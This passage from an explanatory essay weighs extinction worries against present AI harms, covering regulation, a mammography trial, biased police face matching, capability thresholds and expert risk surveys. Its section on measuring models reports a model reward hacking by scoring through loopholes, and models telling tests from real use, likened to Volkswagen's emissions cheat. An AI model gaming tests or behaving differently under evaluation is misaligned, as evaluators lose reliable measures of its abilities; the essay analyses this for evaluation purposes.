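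Other replies by Swoboda and colleagues are weaker. As evidence that companies care about present harm, they note that Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. But those pictures were public. A company has less reason to apologise for a faulty credit score that only the applicant learns about, and the critics worry most about harms of that kind. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint that OpenAI had used agreements to stop staff from reporting risks to regulators, and infer that the company wanted to restrict discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could restrict what its staff say while its chief executive publicly warns about extinction. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, though his employer doesn't affect whether the replies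 are good.

Companies can benefit from the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved people's full attention and that he doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was developing large models at the time, so it had an interest in keeping regulators away from future ones. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that the industry's allies have set up political funds to elect American legislators who oppose AI regulation. Companies seem to use whichever argument suits them, so their choice doesn't show which of the two is true.

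### One executive order, two readings

Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence. O'Sullivan points out that it mentions civil rights, labour and discrimination, but that its strictest duties apply to developers who train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. These developers had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order's provisions on bias, fraud and job losses as a sign that politicians had not been distracted.

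Both descriptions can be accurate, because the first compares the strength of the duties and the second compares the range of subjects. But the weaker duty on present harm is evidence of distraction only if the order would have contained a stronger one if nobody had been concerned about powerful models. Without that concern, the duty might have been even weaker, or there might have been no order. Narayanan used the order as an example of the two camps benefiting from each other despite being generally unwilling to work together. Both lost when President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

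In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues count this against the distraction hypothesis, and it does show that a politician could act on present harm while lawmakers were debating catastrophe. Newsom justified the veto by saying that smaller, specialised models might be just as disruptive, which is close to what the critics say, and that the bill could burden the state's AI companies. The case therefore supports the claim that companies' interests influence regulation, but the argument that helped them was about innovation, not extinction.

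Britain looks more like what the critics describe. O'Sullivan notes that the government built a taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. In Prospect's *Letters* (2026), Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch supports Ball with examples of automated systems that have already hurt people. Facial recognition has led shops to accuse the wrong customers, an algorithm for allocating livers has disadvantaged younger patients, and benefit claimants have faced eviction after a system flagged them as possible fraudsters. She writes that the government has meanwhile weakened the legal protections against automated decisions.

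We would expect this combination if extreme risks were distracting ministers, but also if ministers had relaxed the rules to save money or attract business, so it does not show that one policy caused the other. Better evidence would be a record of officials moving staff from one subject to the other, or of a minister giving extreme risks as the reason for leaving automated decisions alone. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords had warned that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, though it added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

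The two concerns sometimes compete directly. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning bias and abusive language out of training data, which could reduce present harm but might do nothing to control a superintelligence. A laboratory with one team for both jobs would have to choose between them. Other measures serve both purposes. A rule requiring companies to report serious accidents, for instance, would cover both a hospital's faulty sepsis tool and an agent that broke out of a test. Whether concern about extinction harms present-day regulation therefore depends largely on which measures its supporters ask for.

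### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

The religious comparison is older than today's language models. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books about robots and AI. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) develops the comparison, drawing mainly on books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

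| Element | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation in the present world | Good people suffer under the forces of evil | Bodies limit what people can learn, then die |
| A new world | God establishes a kingdom free of evil | Intelligent machines and human minds live in cyberspace |
| Transformed people | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines and live for ever |

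The outcome is certain in both the ancient texts, where God has planned it, and the modern ones, where the evolution of technology makes it inevitable. Geraci attributes this similarity to popular science writers, who mostly reject God but have adopted religious themes of salvation that give their books authority. He contrasts this with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas have helped people accept robots in everyday life without promising that minds will escape their bodies.

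Geraci's evidence that such beliefs can affect budgets is more direct than anything in the headline experiments. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credited him and other advocates with persuading it to double its spending on nanotechnology research. The beliefs in this case were hopeful rather than fearful, and the increase doesn't show that anyone working on present harm lost money. Geraci knew of critics who thought such beliefs turned people away from contemporary problems, and he left open whether the beliefs would weaken movements for social justice.

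The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil much better than it fits Bostrom or Yudkowsky. An essay from the Social Science Research Council uses "millenarianism" for the belief that a utopia will arrive through violent upheaval, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's account nobody survives the upheaval to enjoy a utopia. They also think that people can prevent the disaster by not building the machine, whereas nobody in the Book of Revelation can prevent the end of the world. Both kinds of story do share a sense that the present generation lives at the decisive moment in history. That is a good reason to be suspicious, since many generations have believed it about themselves.

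But the origin of a belief does not show that it is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation, but radiation discovered in the 1960s convinced most physicists that the universe had begun in a hot, dense state. Geraci himself thinks that religious ideas in public debate deserve examination whether or not the predictions are accurate.

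Where a belief comes from matters more when people accept it on somebody's word. A warning is no evidence of danger if the person giving it would do so whether or not the danger was real, perhaps because he grew up with stories about the end of the world or owns shares in a company that gains from them. Any argument he gives may still be good. Ball rightly complains that journalists reported the fears of Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger with "remarkably" little interest in where they came from. Someone who learns only that two researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more can judge that estimate only by how far the researchers can be trusted.

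## Judging the risks and benefits of deployed systems

Most people who judge an AI system can ignore the chance of extinction. A hospital manager wants to know whether software can safely help read mammograms, and a police chief wants to know whether to trust a list of matching faces. Theories of superintelligence are almost no help with these questions. They are more useful when a system can act over many steps or provide information that could help someone cause a disaster, because they suggest tests that an evaluator might otherwise leave out.

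### Breast screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results of this trial, known as MASAI, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

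Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers wanted to know whether fewer readings by radiologists would lead to more interval cancers. They decided that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%.

Doctors found 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio is 0.88, and Gommers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's press account, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*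 (2026), nevertheless presents a 12% reduction as a finding.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, needs more care. Researchers calculate it as

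detected at screening / (detected at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 338/420, or 80.5%, with AI and 262/355, or 73.8%, without. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Suppose that all 76 extra cancers were harmless ones that would never have caused symptoms, and that interval cancers had stayed at 93. Sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4%. A higher figure can therefore reflect useful early detection, overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have hurt anyone) or both. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

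The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. Britain's health service has started a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women, to test whether one specialist is enough for most images, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

A doctor who fears superintelligence and one who thinks it impossible should read these results in the same way, because the system only rates images. Both should judge the results by the choice of comparison, the size of the groups and how long the researchers follow the patients.

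### Unequal errors in police searches

Theories of superintelligence are equally unhelpful when software makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. British police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face that matches a suspect's, and they do so around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores each photograph's similarity to the suspect's picture and can leave out any below a threshold.

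The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software on pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The test database held about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and White people. To count false matches, the laboratory searched for volunteers whose photographs were not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false.

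| Person searched for | Searches that returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The test included 3,914 of these searches, so the figure for White people represents one or two errors at most. The exact ratio between the groups is therefore uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The figures for Black men and Black women also differ greatly, which a study that compared only ethnic groups would have missed.

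At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with nearly 100% when it applied no threshold. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many suspects to miss in order to avoid flagging innocent people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully argued for keeping a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

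A false match may harm someone in the database who looks like the suspect, but not the suspect. How badly depends on what officers do next. The Home Office says a trained user and an investigating officer check every match. But according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, police inspectors found that investigators sometimes acted on a match without corroborating it, and that forces generally could not show that the technology had improved their performance. The Home Office has bought replacement software that it says has no significant differences between groups at suitable settings, but Big Brother Watch says the inspectors found police still using the old software.

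### Benefits that shrink on the way to the user

Measured benefits can be misleading too, especially when the easiest thing to count is several steps away from what people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%. Releases, the finished versions that programmers make available to users, rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers were doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took

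2.8 / 1.3 = 2.2

times as much activity as before. Some of the extra work may have made the software better in ways that a count of releases misses. But a company that judged the benefit by coding activity could have overestimated it sixfold.

Medicine has a similar problem. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that looked only at the model's score would have expected a large improvement and probably seen very little. Doctors may also lose skills by relying on AI. In one study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterward. Because the study was a before-and-after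 comparison, something other than AI could have caused the fall.

### Dangerous-capability thresholds

So far, the evaluators have tested systems on the work their owners wanted done. A general-purpose model can do many other kinds of work, some of it dangerous. According to the orthogonality thesis, skill and goals are separate, so a model's good behavior in ordinary use is weak evidence of how much damage it could do for someone with other aims. That is a reason to measure its dangerous abilities directly.

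Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of some dangerous ability, and promise to put particular protections in place if a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated policies in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and that most such efforts are still voluntary.

OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, for instance, a Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In September,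 *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model.

A developer's assessment of a model's risk can depend heavily on where it sets its thresholds. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements can both be true, because a model can be quite dangerous and still fall below a high threshold. But Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it.

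Specialists in biological weapons would have asked whether a model could help someone make them, even without any theory of superintelligence. The theory deserves more credit for thresholds on a model's ability to speed up AI research. These follow directly from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and few software evaluators would otherwise have thought to ask whether a product could design its successor.

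### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence of risk than a finding that the models do provide such help. Most such tests had measured models' knowledge, and the trial with GPT-4 and doctors shows how little of that knowledge may reach the user.

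Hong and colleagues (February 2026) therefore tested people. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet on a set of laboratory tasks that together represented the main steps of work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is compatible with very different effects. A standard approximation gives a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 2.8, so the models might have cut the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it. The novices with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and an analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range for that factor was 0.74 to 2.62, so the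 direction of the effect is unclear.

In the breast-screening trial, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, whereas here the upper limit is an increase of about 180%. If models made no difference and about 6% of novices succeeded, it would take roughly 3,600 people in each group to rule out an increase of more than 20%. Nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial of that size for every new model.

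The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, or about the well-resourced groups in Anthropic's warning, who would start with trained staff.

### Measuring a model that cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model can complete by itself half the time. In June 2026 METR reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had sometimes cheated, scoring by a loophole instead of doing the task (the reward hacking described earlier). The time horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

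A small example shows how a few runs can matter so much. Evaluators usually fit a curve in which the probability of success, *p*, falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of a task and *b* is how steeply the curve falls each time the length doubles, the time horizon is

*H* = *t* × 2^(ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *b*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.5 and a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails honestly three times.

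| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4/10 = 40% | 9 hours |
| Leave them out | 4/7 = 57% | 24 hours |
| Count them as successes | 7/10 = 70% | 52 hours |

Everyone agrees on what the model did, but the choice of scoring changes the result almost sixfold. Someone who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, though that may understate what the model can do, since it might have managed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the runs where it cheated assumes that it would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the rest, but a model may cheat most where it is least able to succeed. METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The safest conclusion is that GPT-5.6 Sol could do some very long tasks and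 that nobody had a good measure of its limit.

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Ngo and colleagues described this problem in 2022, when models were much worse at recognising a test. The mammogram system doesn't have this problem, because it rates an image the same way whether or not the system is in a trial.

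Regulators could have learned from cars that a product may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had programmed diesel engines to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test. But in that case a regulator could look for the code and the people who wrote it. A language model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it, so the theory of deceptive alignment is useful even to an evaluator who doubts most of its conclusions.

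### Sure benefits and uncertain catastrophes

Even perfect tests would leave governments with a hard choice. Suppose an official can pay for only one of two measures. One is sure to save 500 lives, perhaps by replacing faulty hospital software. The other removes 1% of the risk, *p*, that AI will kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved by the second measure is

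0.01 × *p* × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 × *p*

It beats the sure measure if *p* is greater than

500 / 80,000,000 = 0.00000625

or about six in a million. If *p* were the 10% that Coxon gave when he left Anthropic, the second measure would save 8 million expected lives. If *p* were only one in 10,000, it would still save 8,000. A person can think extinction from AI very unlikely and still find that the calculation favours preventing it.

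The weakest number in the calculation may be the 1%, because nobody has measured how much any policy reduces the risk of extinction. If the policy has one chance in a thousand of working, *p* has to exceed 0.6%. A policy might also backfire. If it has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 49% chance of raising it by 1%, the expected benefit is a fiftieth of the original estimate, and *p* has to exceed about three in 10,000. Nielsen's fear that alignment research speeds up a dangerous race is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

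Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of *p* itself. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there are three ways to estimate a probability: counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires; calculating from well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path; and personal judgement. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no tested theory, so only judgement is left. They think that expressing such a judgement as a number makes it look more authoritative than it is.

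We can't easily find out who judges well, either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at one in a million. After ten years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only

1 / 0.99¹⁰ = 1.1

although their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. A good record of predicting elections doesn't help much, because elections happen often enough for a forecaster to learn from mistakes.

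*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests a way to study the danger without estimating *p*. It divides the path to extinction into steps, from a hazardous use or failure of AI, through its spread and the failure of attempts to stop it, to the loss of any chance of recovery. Each step needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, is evidence about how a failure can start and spread between agents, but provides almost none about whether people scattered around the world could survive a much worse failure. Researchers can study some steps directly, for example by measuring how quickly people notice a failure and stop it.

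But an official with one budget still has to choose. If the rest of the calculation is right, someone who always picks the sure 500 lives is acting as if *p* were below six in a million, which is as bold a judgement as most of the ones Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. They can reply that a government should look for measures that are worthwhile on almost any view, such as better reporting of accidents. This is good advice where such measures exist, but it doesn't help with a decision such as whether to allow anyone to download a very capable model, where the two views recommend opposite things.

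### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The calculation becomes stranger if it includes people who have not been born. Suppose that survival would allow 10¹⁶ people to live in the future. The second measure then beats the sure one whenever *p* is greater than

500 / (0.01 × 10¹⁶) = 0.000000000005

or five in a trillion. At that level, almost any story about how a policy might affect human survival could outweigh 500 definite deaths, and people could tell equally good stories for the opposite policy. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can always promise enough to make the expected value favourable.

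One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But this makes the answer depend on how people divide up the risk. If each of 1,000 laboratories has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, each falls below the cutoff, although together they create a risk of about one in 2,000. Another response is to limit how much an outcome can count, so that a disaster affecting 10¹⁶ people is not a million times worse than one affecting 10¹⁰. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it also means that additional deaths hardly matter beyond some point, which many people find hard to accept.

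People who worry about AI usually answer that, unlike Pascal's mugging, their argument doesn't need tiny probabilities. A 5% chance of disaster is the sort of risk people insure against. This is a good answer if the 5% is roughly right, so the argument depends on how far anyone can trust such estimates.

### Experts' estimates for 24 risks

The largest recent attempt to collect expert estimates of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. The 24 risks included familiar harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, as well as AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

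For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The average probability they gave to catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments did nothing new. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, and how the figures changed when experts assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

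| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

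Using any of these figures as *p* would be a serious mistake. A loss of $100 billion is terrible, but the world has recovered from larger ones. The definition also treats very unequal harms alike. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so on their scale a million deaths would equal $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match. They also warn against combining the risks. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but these risks overlap and nobody asked the experts for a joint estimate.

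The estimates may be too high even for catastrophe as the study defines it. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each rated only the dangers they work on. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although these tournaments set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths.

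The format may also have inflated the figures. Even with countermeasures, experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. People dividing 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, so some of that 5% may come from the number of boxes. The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it is uncertain near the top, where the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

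Still, putting present and speculative harms on one scale was useful because it showed that a panel of people alarmed about AI was not worried only about rogue machines. Inequality and unemployment, along with environmental harm, stayed above 10% with countermeasures, while AI misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%. The experts also judged that users and the public were the most exposed to nearly every risk, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for reducing it.

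### One scheme for misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't rank risks by probability. Bengio and colleagues sort them by how the harm comes about:

- malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- malfunctions, which include both unreliable answers and loss of control;
- systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

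The scheme does not separate present harm from existential risk. It classes both an assistant that invents a medical fact and an agent that escapes from a test as malfunctions, because each does something its developers didn't want. This doesn't imply that the two have the same cause or that fixing one would fix the other.

However, the 2026 edition covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on what it calls "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition discussed. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other assessments, such as one by a United Nations scientific panel. Even so, someone who relied on this edition alone would not read about environmental harm, which Saeri's experts placed among the five worst risks after countermeasures, or about the face-matching software, which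 makes mistakes but is not general-purpose.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may commit themselves to measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues were writing about the most advanced models, but ordinary software can leave officials in the same position. British police were already using facial recognition to search their national database in 2013, ten years before the government commissioned the laboratory's test of the software.
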